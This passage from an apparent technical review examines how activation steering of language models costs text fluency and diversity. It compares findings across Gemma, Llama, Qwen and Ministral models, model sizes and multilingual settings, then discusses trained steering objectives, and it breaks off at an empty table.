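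To test this, they reduced the off-axis part to zero in 25 steps and tried 25 steering strengths at each step. The experiments covered 100 concepts and two instruction-tuned models, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. When more of the off-axis part remained, both the concept and incoherent text appeared at lower steering strengths. Outputs were most stable when the off-axis part was removed completely.

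Gao and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off within the vector, where the same component speeds up both control and breakdown. But shrinking one component also shortens the whole vector, which weakens the steering and would by itself delay both the concept and the incoherence. If the two components are equally long, removing one shortens the vector by 29%. Comparing the vectors at equal control would show whether the off-axis component makes the text less coherent for the same amount of control.

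They also found that two prompts with similar axes did not begin to show the concept at similar strengths (the correlation was −0.03). A value of α that suits one prompt may therefore be too high for another with a similar axis. If every prompt is steered with the same α, some outputs will break down at strengths too low for others to show the concept at all.

### How small errors compound

A language model's output becomes part of its input, so if steering makes an odd word slightly more likely and the model writes it, that word affects every later prediction. Steering is also applied again at each token, and attention in later layers uses activations from earlier tokens that steering has already changed.

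The KL divergence between the steered and unsteered distributions over whole texts is exactly the sum of the expected divergences at each token, given the steered text so far. If the average stays constant at 0.02 per token, the total is 0.1 after five tokens and 4 after two hundred, which is already a large difference.

A small steering push can end in a loop because each repetition of a word usually makes the model more likely to write it again. Suppose a steered model writes "carrots" with a probability of 10%, and each consecutive "carrots" adds 10 percentage points to the chance of another. The probability of five in a row is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.0012, which is 120 times what it would be at a steady 10%.

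Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, found a component of steering vectors whose effect also builds up over an answer. They measured the curvature of the model's response, meaning how abruptly the probability of a chosen first token changes as the steering vector moves in each direction. A few directions were extremely sensitive. In three instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the 15 most sensitive directions accounted for only 1 to 5% of the squared length of a difference-of-means vector. Removing the vector's components along those directions shortened it by less than 3% and rotated it by at most 13 degrees.

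Removing the sensitive part barely changed measurements on the first token. Over answers of 80 to 150 tokens, however, that part accounted for a disproportionate share of the gap between the steered and unsteered next-token distributions, and removing it improved scores in all 25 conditions. The scores came from classifiers for the target behaviours, so they show better control in longer text but don't measure prose quality. Even so, much of the gap evidently didn't contribute to the target behaviours.

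*A Coin Flip Per Token* also attributes repetition and rising perplexity partly to the intervention accumulating across tokens. Its safeguards improved the text while the steering stayed the same. One safeguard only lowers the probability of tokens the model has already generated, which interrupts loops without changing the activations. Because the test switched the safeguards on and off together, it doesn't show how much of the damage came from the model conditioning on its own repetitive text and how much came from the altered activations.

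### Which costs are avoidable

Some of the measured increase in cross-entropy is unavoidable if steering is to achieve its goal. In the three-word example, steering at α = 3 raises the probability of the two target words from 10% to 87% and increases cross-entropy by 1.58. Any method that reached 87% would increase cross-entropy by at least 1.50, because "music" has to become less likely. Taimeskhanov and colleagues are therefore right that steering always degrades prediction in their model, but this implies little about fluency, since a model that wrote flawless prose about vegetables would also be worse at predicting ordinary web text.

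The loss of variety in the example is avoidable. The smallest change to the word probabilities that brings the target words to a combined 87% keeps them in their original proportions, with "carrots" at 9% and "vegetables" at 78%. Steering puts them at 60% and 27% because it favours the word most typical of the target.

Steering also seems largely able to avoid moving activations away from the manifold when a prompt can get the same model to write fluent text with the target behaviour. The model normally produces the activations behind that text, so a suitable intervention could in principle reach them, though perhaps not by adding the same vector to every token. If no prompt produces the behaviour, moving away from the manifold may be unavoidable.

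The linear-quadratic argument also allows for improvement, since a vector that adds less noise has a smaller b. Wolf and colleagues assume that steering creates random noise in other abilities, but they note that fine-tuning doesn't necessarily do so. Overlap between concepts sets a firmer limit, because no fixed vector can leave every other concept unchanged when there are more concepts than dimensions. But training can influence which concepts the vector disturbs, and many of them will be irrelevant to the text being generated.

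## Does the cost differ between model families and languages?

Steering at the same nominal strength can change one model's tone without degrading its text, but make another repeat itself and a third produce nonsense. Some of this variation comes from the experiments rather than the models, because researchers also use different layers, vectors and actual amounts of steering. Comparisons between languages have the same problem, and measures of fluency are less reliable outside English.

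### Base and instruction-tuned models

Macocco and colleagues tested base and instruction-tuned versions of four models, and steering affected the two versions very differently. In the base versions, the three steering methods could introduce a concept such as "carrot", but the text became clearly less fluent and less relevant to the prompt. In the tuned versions, concept ratings barely rose above those of the unsteered models, and most outputs were indistinguishable from unsteered ones. When asked to "Imagine a world", a tuned model would describe a world competently but leave out the concept. The difference was smaller for toxicity removal, where steering usually had at least a mild effect on the tuned models too.

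Steering barely affected the tuned models, so their near-maximum fluency is poor evidence of stability. Macocco and colleagues report one setting for each method and model, so their results can't show whether steering strong enough to affect the tuned models would have reduced fluency more or less than in the base models.

Instruction-tuned models can still be steered. The Gemma 2 models in the 23-method comparison by Yang and colleagues were instruction-tuned, and A-PSR steered them strongly with little loss of fluency. Difference of means had much less effect on the same models, so the resistance of tuned models may be mostly to simple vectors at moderate strengths. Macocco and colleagues also derived the vectors for tuned and base models from different contexts. For the tuned models, they placed each example sentence in a chat, as the assistant's reply to "Tell me something", which could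 have made those vectors weaker or stronger than the base models' vectors.

### Three outcomes in small models

In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) steered nine models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters towards emotions such as calm, hostility and desperation. Each steering vector was the mean activation on text about an emotion minus the mean activation on neutral text. At every layer, Jeong scaled the vector to a fraction of the activation's length, set by the steering strength, and added it to the activation. A strength of 0.02 means 2% of the activation's length. An outside classifier found the expected change of emotion in 37 of 40 cases.

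To describe the damage, Jeong compared the perplexity of the outputs at the lowest and highest strengths and sorted the models into three groups.

| Model | Version | Perplexity at 0.005 | Perplexity at 0.05 | Outcome according to Jeong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million) | Base | 29.8 | 52.1 | Coherent change |
| Gemma 2 (2 billion) | Base | 29.8 | 5.0 | Coherent change |
| Gemma 2 (2 billion) | Tuned | 47.5 | 41.4 | Coherent change |
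| Gemma 3 (1 billion) | Base | 39.8 | 25.1 | Repetitive collapse |
| Gemma 3 (1 billion) | Tuned | 60.5 | 19.6 | Repetitive collapse |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | Base | 14.9 | 1,869.8 | Incoherent text |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | Tuned | 28.7 | 1,252.9 | Incoherent text |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | Base | 78.8 | 958.8 | Incoherent text |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | Tuned | 40.8 | 958.8 | Incoherent text |

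The repetitive outputs contained strings such as "contentment contentment". The base and tuned versions of a model were always in the same group, so here tuning did not change how the text degraded.

The boundary between the first two groups is unclear. Jeong attributes Gemma 3's falling perplexity to its loops, but perplexity fell even further, from 29.8 to 5.0, in the base version of Gemma 2, which is classed as coherent. Gemma 2's text may have been better, but these figures are not evidence of that. The two Qwen versions have the same perplexity at the highest strength, which suggests that they produced the same text or that the table contains an error.

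Jeong concludes that the outcome depends on architecture rather than size. The smallest model stayed coherent while the largest became incoherent, so bigger models are not always safer. However, Jeong steered only one size from each model generation, so the study can't separate the effects of architecture and size. Jeong also suggests that the Gemma 3 models repeated themselves because a billion parameters gave them too little capacity, but this doesn't fit the good result for GPT-2.

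Deeper models also receive more pushes when every layer is steered. A strength of 0.05 at every layer would add up to 60% of the activation's length in a 12-layer model and 140% in a 28-layer model, if that length stayed constant and nothing counteracted the pushes. Some of the models that broke down may just have received a larger total push.

### Llama and Ministral on personality traits

*Activation-Space Personality Steering* compares instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Ministral models, each with 8 billion parameters. A judge model rated fluency and traits such as openness and extraversion from 1 to 5. In answers to questions about social situations, the average difference in trait ratings between steering up and steering down was about 2.1 points for Llama and about 2.7 to 3.2 for Ministral. Llama's fluency mostly stayed above 4, while Ministral's fell as low as 3.3. The paper concludes that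 Llama is more stable and Ministral more controllable.

The same models and three others also answered a personality questionnaire. The averages below come from the published scores for the five traits, with each trait steered in both directions.

| Model | Gap between high and low steering | Fluency without steering | Fluency with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 2.64 | 4.68 | 4.32 |
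| Ministral (8 billion) | 2.30 | 4.62 | 4.11 |
| Mistral Small (24 billion) | 2.52 | 4.60 | 4.25 |
| Qwen2.5 (14 billion) | 2.40 | 4.78 | 4.62 |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion) | 2.80 | 3.92 | 3.50 |

Llama again lost less fluency than Ministral (0.36 against 0.51 points), but this time it also had the larger gap. The reversal comes from neuroticism, where Ministral already scored 1.0 without steering and couldn't go any lower. Without that trait, the gaps are almost equal, at 2.55 for Llama and 2.63 for Ministral. Llama therefore stayed more fluent on both tests, but Ministral was more controllable on only one.

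Even the difference in fluency may not come from the model families themselves. The researchers chose the highest steering strength that kept average fluency at 3.5 or above, so the fluency of the steered models partly reflects that cutoff. They also chose a layer for each trait and added a second layer that depended on the prompt, so each row of the table reflects these settings as well as the model. Plotting each model's best fluency at each level of control would show whether Llama really keeps more fluency at the same level.

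### Size

Macocco and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. As size increased, fluency and relevance rose, steering became less effective, and prompting became more effective. They suggest that larger models may have stronger biases that are harder to change.

The results from Yang and colleagues suggest the opposite. Difference of means gave more control on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model than on the 2-billion one, and reduced fluency about half as much. HyperSteer also gave more control on the larger model and reduced fluency less. A-PSR gave somewhat more control on the larger model but reduced fluency slightly more.

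Both findings could be right, because Yang and colleagues searched for a good strength for each method on each model, while Macocco and colleagues recommend such a search for two of their methods but show only one setting. If the larger Qwen models needed stronger steering, they would seem both harder to steer and more fluent at a setting that suited the smaller ones. The same caution applies to Braun and colleagues' study of summaries, where larger models stayed coherent at strengths that ruined the output of smaller ones. Evidence that larger models lose less fluency for the same amount of control comes mainly from two sizes of one family.

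### The size of a push

*Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues, 2026) reports even larger differences in activation length than those given earlier: about 25 for Llama 3.2 3B, about 1,150 for Qwen3 4B and more than 10,000 for Gemma 3 4B. Comparing these models at the same absolute steering strength would mostly measure the difference in activation length.

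Activation length probably also explains why steering in the emotion study raised the target emotion's component by as little as 16 in Llama and as much as 7,591 in Gemma 3. Jeong attributes much of this difference to the shape of Gemma 3's activation space, where unrelated sentences have activations pointing in almost the same direction (an average cosine of 0.988, compared with 0.686 in Llama). But Jeong's pushes were proportional to the activation's length, so a model with longer activations received longer pushes and would show larger shifts whatever the shape of its activation space. The shifts were smallest in Llama, larger in Qwen and largest in Gemma 3, which is also the order of the activation lengths, although those lengths come from other Qwen and Gemma models.

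The internal shifts averaged 1.33 times as large in the instruction-tuned Llama as in the base version, 1.21 times as large in Gemma 2 and about the same in Qwen. In Gemma 3, they were smaller in the tuned model for four of the five targets. The larger shifts do not show that tuned models register the push and keep it out of the text, because the push itself raises the component, whatever the model then writes.

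Two ways of standardising the push are in use. The first divides its length by the activation's length:

ρ = ‖h' − h‖ / ‖h‖.

The second unit measures the push against the natural distance between texts with and without the target. *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) uses this unit to set the strength, so that α = 1 moves an activation by the average distance between two languages, and also records ρ, the size of the push relative to the activation's length. The same push can have equal strength in two models by one unit and different strengths by the other. Suppose activations have length 100 in both models, but English and Chinese are 10 apart along the steering direction in one and 40 apart in the other. A push of 10 gives ρ = 0.1 in both, but it covers the whole distance in the first model and a quarter of it in the second. Neither unit guarantees equal control, so researchers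 still have to measure the effect on the text.

### Informal style in nine languages

A steering vector can work in languages that were not used to build it. In *A Universal Vibe?*, Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026) looked for a direction that controls informality in the 9-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model. They collected English, Hebrew and Russian sentences in which the same word had either a literal or a slang meaning, such as "sick" meaning ill or impressive. They ranked SAE features by how much more often each one was active on the slang uses. Ten features at layer 20 were among the top 100 in all three languages. When they shuffled the slang and literal labels 10,000 times, the overlap averaged 0.74 features and never exceeded seven. They averaged the decoder directions of the ten shared features and scaled the result to length 1 to get the steering vector.

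Kialy and colleagues had the model complete 20 sentences in each of nine languages at six steering strengths from −150 to 100. GPT-4o-mini scored the formality of the completions from 0 to 1, and formality fell in all nine languages as strength increased. In the six languages that had supplied no data (German, Japanese, Hindi, Thai, Georgian and Amharic), the average fell from 0.55 at the lowest strength to 0.25 at the highest. The model often used local slang instead of translating English expressions. For example, in one steered Russian completion it called a film a "bomb".

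Perplexity stayed stable over this range and rose sharply above 100, whether it was computed with the steered model or with outside ones. However, perplexity can fail to detect loops. About 90% of outputs stayed in the intended language, and most of the others switched to English. The share that stayed in the intended language was above 95% for Hebrew, Russian and Japanese, and above 80% for each of the other languages.

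The lapse rate at a strength of 100 was probably higher than one in ten, because the 90% combines all six strengths, including zero and the three that made the text more formal, where lapses were rarer. For example, if 94% of outputs stayed in the right language at five strengths and 70% at the sixth, the combined figure would still be 90%. These lapses are also easy to miss, because a fluency judge may give full marks to a good English sentence that should have been in Thai.

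The pull towards English may come from the features themselves. Kialy and colleagues listed the words that each feature's direction promotes. One feature that responded to Hebrew and Russian slang, but not to English slang, promoted the English words "stuff", "crazy" and "gonna". If the features in the steering vector do the same, making a Georgian sentence more casual also makes English words more likely.

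Models can also lapse into languages other than English. In the emotion study, strengths of 0.03 and above made Qwen2.5 produce Chinese words in response to English prompts. These words fitted the emotion without naming it. For example, steering towards desperation produced a word for "searched", and steering towards hostility produced a word for "invade". Jeong found this in only one model family and for a few emotions, but it suggests that checking only for lapses into English would be too narrow.

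### Sentiment in eleven languages

Laurent and colleagues compared a vector from English with one pooled from eleven languages. They used a dictionary of words that people had rated from 0 (very negative) to 1 (very positive), rather than example sentences. Each vector was the difference between the means for words rated above 0.8 and words rated below 0.2. They added only the coordinates that had helped a classifier tell the two groups apart, because adding the whole vector had often produced gibberish in preliminary tests on Qwen and Llama.

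The three base models then continued 1,000 neutral sentences in each language. An output counted as a success if GPT-4.1 judged that it had the intended sentiment and a language detector confirmed it was in the right language. The table shows the success rates in per cent for five of the languages, first with the English vector and then with the pooled vector.

| Language | Gemma 3 (4 billion) | Qwen3 (4 billion) | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) |
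|---|---|---|---|
| English | 95.0 / 94.3 | 44.5 / 45.1 | 66.4 / 65.8 |
| Chinese | 86.8 / 86.2 | 53.4 / 48.0 | 34.3 / 33.1 |
| Basque | 54.7 / 60.7 | 9.2 / 12.2 | 19.6 / 20.4 |
| Hausa | 54.6 / 58.9 | 1.8 / 2.1 | 9.3 / 9.6 |
| Javanese | 37.8 / 37.9 | 10.2 / 9.8 | 4.7 / 4.2 |

In a preliminary test on five languages, Laurent and colleagues raised the steering strength from 0.5 to 1. The English vector caused widespread collapse near the top of this range, especially in Qwen and Llama, producing text too incoherent to rate for sentiment. The pooled vector was generally steadier, although Gemma collapsed at strength 1 with it too.

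They explain the collapse by a mismatch of scale. English sentiment words produce a long vector, which may push activations in a language such as Javanese far outside their usual range. In Gemma, even the pooled vector had a length of about 5,000, while the typical length for Javanese was about 2,000. A push that is moderate for English can therefore be 2.5 times as long as anything typical of Javanese. (The actual push was smaller than this, because only the selected coordinates were added and the strength was usually below 1.)

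Pooling shortens the vector whenever the languages' vectors for positive sentiment point in different directions. If two languages give vectors of length 10 at right angles, their average has a length of 7.1. At the same α, the pooled vector then steers less strongly, which may explain at least part of its steadiness. This is consistent with the preliminary test, where the best strength was 0.5 for the English vector in every model but 0.75 or 1 for the pooled one.

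The success rates in the table are a fairer comparison because they use those tuned strengths, and they show a much smaller advantage for pooling. The pooled vector did better in 14 of the 21 combinations of language and model for the seven medium- and low-resource languages, but in only 2 of 12 for the four high-resource languages. Its largest gain was 6.0 percentage points, for Basque in Gemma, and its largest loss was 5.4, for Chinese in Qwen, a model with especially strong training in Chinese. Pooling seems to help somewhat in languages to which English transfers poorly and to hurt slightly in those where the model already performs well.

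The differences between families are far larger than the effect of pooling, but the study did not measure fluency, so they don't show how much fluency each family lost. An output can fail because its sentiment stayed neutral, it switched language or it was broken. Laurent and colleagues note that Qwen and Llama often stayed neutral, particularly in Hausa and Sundanese, which suggests that the steering was too weak rather than too damaging. The models also ran with different sampling settings.

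### Switching the output language

When steering changes the output language, the damage to text quality depends on both the layer and the direction of the switch. Srivastav steered a 2-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model and the 1-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 between English and either Chinese or Spanish. The steering direction for each pair was the main axis of variation that best separated the two languages in 20,000 pairs of sentences. Srivastav measured how the share of output in the target language and the rate of repeated phrases varied with layer and steering strength across more than 1.2 million outputs.

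The final layer was the most responsive in both models and the most prone to repetition. In Qwen, any push towards Chinese at layer 24 made almost all the output Chinese, but the text tended to get stuck repeating itself. Layers 17 to 23 were less prone to this. At layer 17 and a strength of 3, 95% of characters were Chinese and the repetition rate was 0.043. A push of the same length in a random direction rarely switched the language. At layer 18 and a strength of 5, it produced 3% Chinese, compared with 99% for the language direction.

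Srivastav says the final layers consistently collapse, which seems overstated. At layer 24 and a strength of 0.5, the output was 98% Chinese with a repetition rate of 0.036, slightly lower than at layer 17. The last layer may just need much weaker steering.

The usable layers also changed with the language pair. Steering Qwen from English to Spanish worked at layers 5 to 7 and 17 to 21, while steering it from Spanish to English worked best at layers 12 to 17. Llama could be steered towards Chinese as early as layers 4 to 6, where Qwen was hard to steer. A study that uses the same layer for every language could therefore report a large loss of text quality for Spanish and a small one for Chinese, or the reverse, depending on the layer.

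With Chinese prompts, removing the language direction at the last layer cut the Chinese share of the output from 89% to 18% in Qwen and from 93% to 26% in Llama, and the models mostly wrote English instead. This fits the lapses into English in the informality study. If steering disturbs whatever keeps a model writing in Hindi or Georgian, the model will probably switch to English.

Repetition rates miss some of the damage. One of Srivastav's examples of successful steering into Spanish begins "Esper que", where correct Spanish has "Espero que" ("I hope that"). The sentence doesn't repeat anything, and a language detector would correctly classify it as Spanish, but a Spanish reader would notice the mistake at once.

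### Measuring fluency outside English

Judge models match human ratings less closely in some languages than in English. Kialy and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini's formality scores with those of a fluent speaker on 30 outputs per language. The correlation was 0.77 in English and 0.80 in German, but 0.47 in Hebrew and 0.37 in Russian. With only 30 outputs, the true value for Russian could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.64. People also agreed less in Hebrew, where two human raters' scores correlated at 0.62, compared with 0.81 in English. The team did not check the judge in the other five languages.

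Laurent and colleagues found a similar drop for sentiment. GPT-4.1 correctly labeled 97% of a sample of English outputs and 78% of a Javanese sample. Of the 50 Javanese outputs it labeled positive, a native speaker agreed with only 36.

Neither check concerned fluency, but a judge that misses the tone of a Javanese sentence may well miss awkward grammar in it. Random errors make languages look more alike and weaken the measured effect of steering. In the informality study, the correlation between strength and formality was −0.51 in English and −0.33 in Georgian, and some of this variation could come from the judge. Systematic errors are worse, because a judge that rates all Georgian text as slightly odd would indicate a fluency problem that steering did not cause. Comparing steered and unsteered text in the same language corrects for a constant bias, but not for a judge's failure to detect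 new mistakes.

Tokenisers also complicate comparisons between languages. The neutral prompts in the sentiment study averaged about 8.5 tokens in English for all three models, but 17.4 in Icelandic and 14.4 in Javanese for Llama. Steering Llama at every token therefore intervenes about twice as often in an Icelandic sentence as in its English equivalent. A limit of 128 tokens also allows about half as much Icelandic text, so damage that builds up over a long answer is less likely to appear.

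Perplexity also depends on the tokeniser. Suppose a model gives a word a probability of 1 in 100. If the word is a single token, its perplexity is 100. If the tokeniser splits it into two tokens with a probability of 1 in 10 each, the word is equally likely, but its perplexity per token is 10. Text in a language whose words split into more tokens can therefore have a lower perplexity without being more fluent.

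Word counts are just as hard to compare across languages. Basque nouns take many endings, so a Basque text can have a higher type-token ratio than an English text that repeats itself just as much. Thai and Japanese are written without spaces between words, so the ratio depends on the program used to divide the text into words. Srivastav's repetition rates were about 0.04 for output steered into Chinese and 0.12 for output steered into English, but ordinary English and Chinese text may repeat short sequences at different rates, so these figures don't show that steering towards English does three times the damage.

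## Can the steering vector be trained to do less damage?

Training can adjust a steering vector using feedback on the model's output, which a plain difference of means doesn't use. An optimiser changes only the intervention, not the model's weights, and the training objective can include a penalty for damage. Yang and colleagues found that trained interventions tend to do better, which is encouraging. But trained methods usually also have more data, labels and adjustable parameters than a difference of means, and any of these could explain the improvement.

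### The objective and its penalties

Most of these methods minimise something of the form

L(v) = T(v) + λ₁R₁(v) + λ₂R₂(v) + …

The target term T is small when the steered model shows the target. Each R measures one kind of damage, and its weight λ sets how much control is worth giving up to avoid it. The usual candidates for R are:

- Vector length, ‖v‖². This limits how far the activation moves, and treats all directions alike.
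- Sparsity, Σ|vᵢ|. This pulls every coordinate towards zero by the same amount, so small ones reach zero exactly. If the amount is 0.1, (0.9, 0.3, −0.05) becomes (0.8, 0.2, 0). A length penalty would shrink all three by the same percentage.
- KL divergence from the unsteered model. This penalises changes in the next-token probabilities, however large or small the change in the activation.
- Language-modelling loss, which is cross-entropy on well-written example texts. It rises when steering makes good text unlikely.
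- Diversity. A penalty could discourage outputs that resemble one another. None of the methods below has one, although one of them uses the name "diversity loss" for something else.

### Why direction matters

Suppose a small change d to an activation raises the target score by g·d, where g = (1, 1), and costs a KL divergence of

½dᵀFd, with F = diag(1, 9),

which is ½(d₁² + 9d₂²). Both coordinates help the target equally, but the second disturbs the model's predictions nine times as much. With a KL budget of 0.5, the direction of the step makes a large difference.

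| Direction | Step d | KL divergence | Gain in target score |
|---|---|---|---|
| g | (0.32, 0.32) | 0.5 | 0.63 |
| F⁻¹g | (0.95, 0.11) | 0.5 | 1.05 |

No other step gains more than 1.05 at this budget. The better direction can also reduce damage instead of adding control, reaching a gain of 0.63 at a KL divergence of only 0.18. The trade-off remains, because the highest possible gain at a budget K is about 1.49√K, so doubling the gain takes four times the divergence.

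The example also shows that the length penalty can't improve the step's direction. The step that maximises g·d − (λ/2)‖d‖² is d = g/λ, so raising λ only shortens the step, as lowering α would. Replacing ‖d‖² with dᵀFd changes the maximising step to F⁻¹g/λ, which points in the better direction.

Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, derive F for vectors added just before the prediction head. It is

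F = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W,

where W is the head's matrix and p holds the unsteered probabilities. With this F, dᵀFd is the variance of the changes in the logits, weighted by p. Raising the logit of a token with a probability of 50% by 1 therefore costs about 0.125, while doing the same for a token with a probability of 1% costs about 0.005. Raising every logit equally costs nothing, because the probabilities stay the same.

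MISVO learns a separate vector for each position in the answer to one prompt. It samples several answers, scores them with a reward function, and moves the vectors towards higher reward while subtracting λFu, where u is the current vector. The tests covered a preference task and a programming task, with four models of roughly 1 to 14 billion parameters. MISVO achieved the highest average reward in six of the seven combinations of model and task. Its diversity and coherence scores were comparable to those of best-of-N sampling, which generates many unsteered answers and keeps the best.

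The reward is for the best answer in the whole search, so it is a weaker guide to a typical steered answer. The quadratic formula is also accurate only for small pushes. Entesari and colleagues prove that the penalty's gradient matches that of the full KL divergence to first order, but their error bound grows with the size of the pushes at all the other positions.

### Limits on length

Fawzi, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PIVOT*, penalise vector length directly. They wanted a tutoring model to make specific teaching moves, such as giving a hint or asking a student to justify a step. They trained vectors for seven moves on a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, with each vector acting at 12 layers. Training repeats four steps:

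1. The model, steered with the current vectors, replies to students in recorded tutoring conversations.
2. A judge model labels the move in each reply, and two more judges discard replies that are irrelevant or badly formed.
3. The program pairs replies that show the wanted move with replies that show another one.
4. The optimiser changes the vectors so that the steered model prefers the wanted reply by more than the unsteered model does. The objective adds λ times the average squared length of the vectors over the layers.

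Replies usually showed the wanted move most often at a steering strength between 1 and 2. Relevance and fluency stayed near their unsteered levels at moderate strengths and fell sharply beyond 2. At a strength of 1.5, on mathematics conversations not used in training, 88.9% of replies showed the wanted move, 87.9% were fluent and 75.0% were relevant. On conversations from a university course, a source not used in training, 80.6% showed the move, 86.8% were fluent and 75.2% were relevant.

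It isn't clear that the length penalty contributed to this. The ablations, which remove or replace one part of a method at a time, tested the choice of layers and the weighting of the pairs, but not the penalty. α also rescales the vectors after training, so doubling α would cancel the effect of a penalty that halved every vector.

With several layers, though, a squared penalty can change how the push is distributed. A push of 12 at one layer gives a penalty of 144, while a push of 1 at each of 12 layers gives a total of 12, so spreading the push lowers the penalty. For all seven moves, Fawzi and colleagues found that steering 12 layers produced the wanted move significantly more often than steering layer 20 alone with the same total vector length. They compared only control, so the result doesn't show that spreading the push also protects the text.

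The filter in the second step may protect fluency more than the length penalty does. It removes broken replies from both sides of each pair, so training never rewards a broken reply for showing the right move.

### Limits on where the intervention acts

Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, use sparsity to leave most of the network alone. Their method is called LinEAS, which is also the title of the conference version. At each chosen layer, it multiplies every coordinate of the activation by one learned number and adds another:

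T(z) = ω ⊙ z + b,

where ⊙ means coordinate by coordinate. With ω = 1 and b = 0, the layer is unchanged.

The target term compares activations on two sets of texts, such as toxic and harmless ones, which need not be paired. For each coordinate, it sorts the values from each set and averages the squared differences between values of the same rank. If the toxic texts give 1, 3 and 5 and the harmless texts give 6, 2 and 4, the sorted values differ by 1 at every rank, so adding 1 to the toxic values makes the two sets match. All the maps are trained together on the sum of these distances over all layers.

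Joint training matters because a change at one layer carries forward. Suppose the toxic and harmless values differ by 6 at each of three layers. If each layer's map learns to close the gap without allowing for the others, the third layer receives three pushes of 6 and overshoots by 12. Joint training can close the gap at the first layer and leave the other two alone. (Linear AcT, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, partly avoids the problem by fitting the layers in order.)

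One part of the penalty returns individual coordinates to ω = 1 and b = 0, and another part does the same for whole layers. The penalty's overall weight is γ. Rodríguez and colleagues report that the sparse version improved on earlier methods while changing 100 to 1,000 times fewer coordinates.

In the main toxicity experiment, however, γ was zero. Trained on 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences, LinEAS cut the rate of toxic output from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model by a factor of 5.5. On that model and a small Qwen model, it matched or beat a much stronger competitor, which fine-tuned the model using the same toxicity classifier that later scored the outputs. These results are evidence for training the layers jointly, but not for the sparsity penalty.

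The evidence on text quality is also indirect. Rodríguez and colleagues measured perplexity on Wikipedia sentences and accuracy on MMLU, neither of which measures the quality of the text the steered model writes. They disregarded the toxicity scores of contrastive activation addition because the method had damaged the models so badly, and random text is rarely toxic. But they ran it only at its default strength of 1, so the comparison doesn't show how it would perform at the same level of control.

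*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) extends LinEAS with a learned strength that can differ between activations. When the objective contained only the target term, the learned strengths were close to 1 everywhere, because changing an activation carried no penalty. The extended objective therefore also penalises deviations from the original activations.

### Keeping good text likely

The clearest evidence that a penalty on text quality matters comes from He, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SAE-SSV*. Their method restricts the steering vector to a few SAE features and then trains it:

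1. Encode labelled examples, such as positive and negative film reviews, with an existing SAE. Keep the 128 features whose averages differ most between the two classes relative to the variation within each class.
2. Train 50 linear classifiers on random parts of the data using only those features. Average their weights and keep the smallest set of features that separates the classes best.
3. Start from the difference between the two class averages on those features, and train the vector by gradient descent.

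The training objective is

‖z' − μ⁺‖² − ‖z' − μ⁻‖² + 0.5 × (language-modelling loss) + 0.01 × Σ|vᵢ|,

where z' = z + v is the steered list of feature strengths and μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the class averages.

The first two terms look as though they would pull z' to the centre of the positive class and stop there. Expanding the squares gives

−2z'·(μ⁺ − μ⁻) + constant,

which keeps falling for as long as v grows along μ⁺ − μ⁻. The sparsity penalty also grows at a constant rate, so it can hold back only those features on which the classes barely differ. Unless training stops early or rescales the vector, the language-modelling loss is the only thing in the objective that can limit the push on the other features.

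He and colleagues tested this term on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model, steering it towards positive sentiment. The table gives percentages of outputs. "Disordered" outputs are incoherent, repetitive, contradictory or off the task.

| Version | Target shown | Original sentiment kept | Disordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 12.3 | 79.2 | 8.5 |
| Vector before training | 13.7 | 73.9 | 12.4 |
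| Trained without the language-modelling loss | 28.6 | 28.1 | 43.3 |
| Full method | 63.2 | 23.5 | 13.3 |

Adding the language-modelling loss more than doubled success and cut disorder by 30 percentage points. Because success also rose, weaker control can't explain the drop in disorder, but steering strength still could. If the vector trained without this loss was too long, a smaller α might have recovered much of the difference. The vector before training may have been too weak, since ordinary difference of means reached 45.6% on the same model and task. Testing each version at a range of strengths would show whether the language-modelling loss finds a better direction or only a less damaging length. The ablation doesn't include a version without the sparsity penalty, and most of the sparsity comes from selecting the features beforehand.

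The main experiments covered three models and three targets: positive sentiment, right-leaning politics and false statements. SAE-SSV had the highest success rate in all nine combinations. It is also one of the few methods whose evaluation included diversity within outputs. MTLD rose slightly for sentiment and politics while it fell with every competing method. For false statements it fell by 0.31 to 0.39, compared with 0.70 to 0.81 for the two strongest competitors. (He and colleagues say that entropy, another measure of variety, often increased slightly too, but their table shows it falling in all nine cases, though by less than with the other methods.)

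The protection weakened on new data. On another set of film reviews, steering raised success from 20.2% to 37.8% and disorder from 16.7% to 28.7%. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, success at producing falsehoods rose from 32.4% to 48.9%, but disorder rose from 9.8% to 41.3%. The language-modelling loss preserves good text like the training examples but seems to protect other text less. The vector's content may also contribute, since its ten largest sentiment features include one for punctuation and one for legal injunctions, which probably reflect the particular training reviews.

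SPLIT, the method that Xu, Wu and colleagues designed from their account of preference and utility, limits the target term itself. Its objective is

L = λ₊L₊ + λ₋L₋ + γ max(0, θ − (L₋ − L₊)),

where L₊ and L₋ are the language-modelling losses on an answer with the target and a matching answer with its opposite. The difference L₋ − L₊ is the preference for the target. With θ = 2, losses of L₊ = 3 and L₋ = 3.5 leave a preference of 0.5, so the last term is 1.5γ. Once L₋ reaches 5, the last term is zero, and the remaining objective only tries to keep both answers likely. Training therefore has no reason to increase the preference beyond θ.

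The table gives average ratings from 0 to 2 for steering vectors on ten sets of *AxBench* concepts, first for concept expression and then for the harmonic mean of concept expression, relevance and fluency.

| Training objective | Gemma 2 (9 billion) | Qwen2.5 (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|
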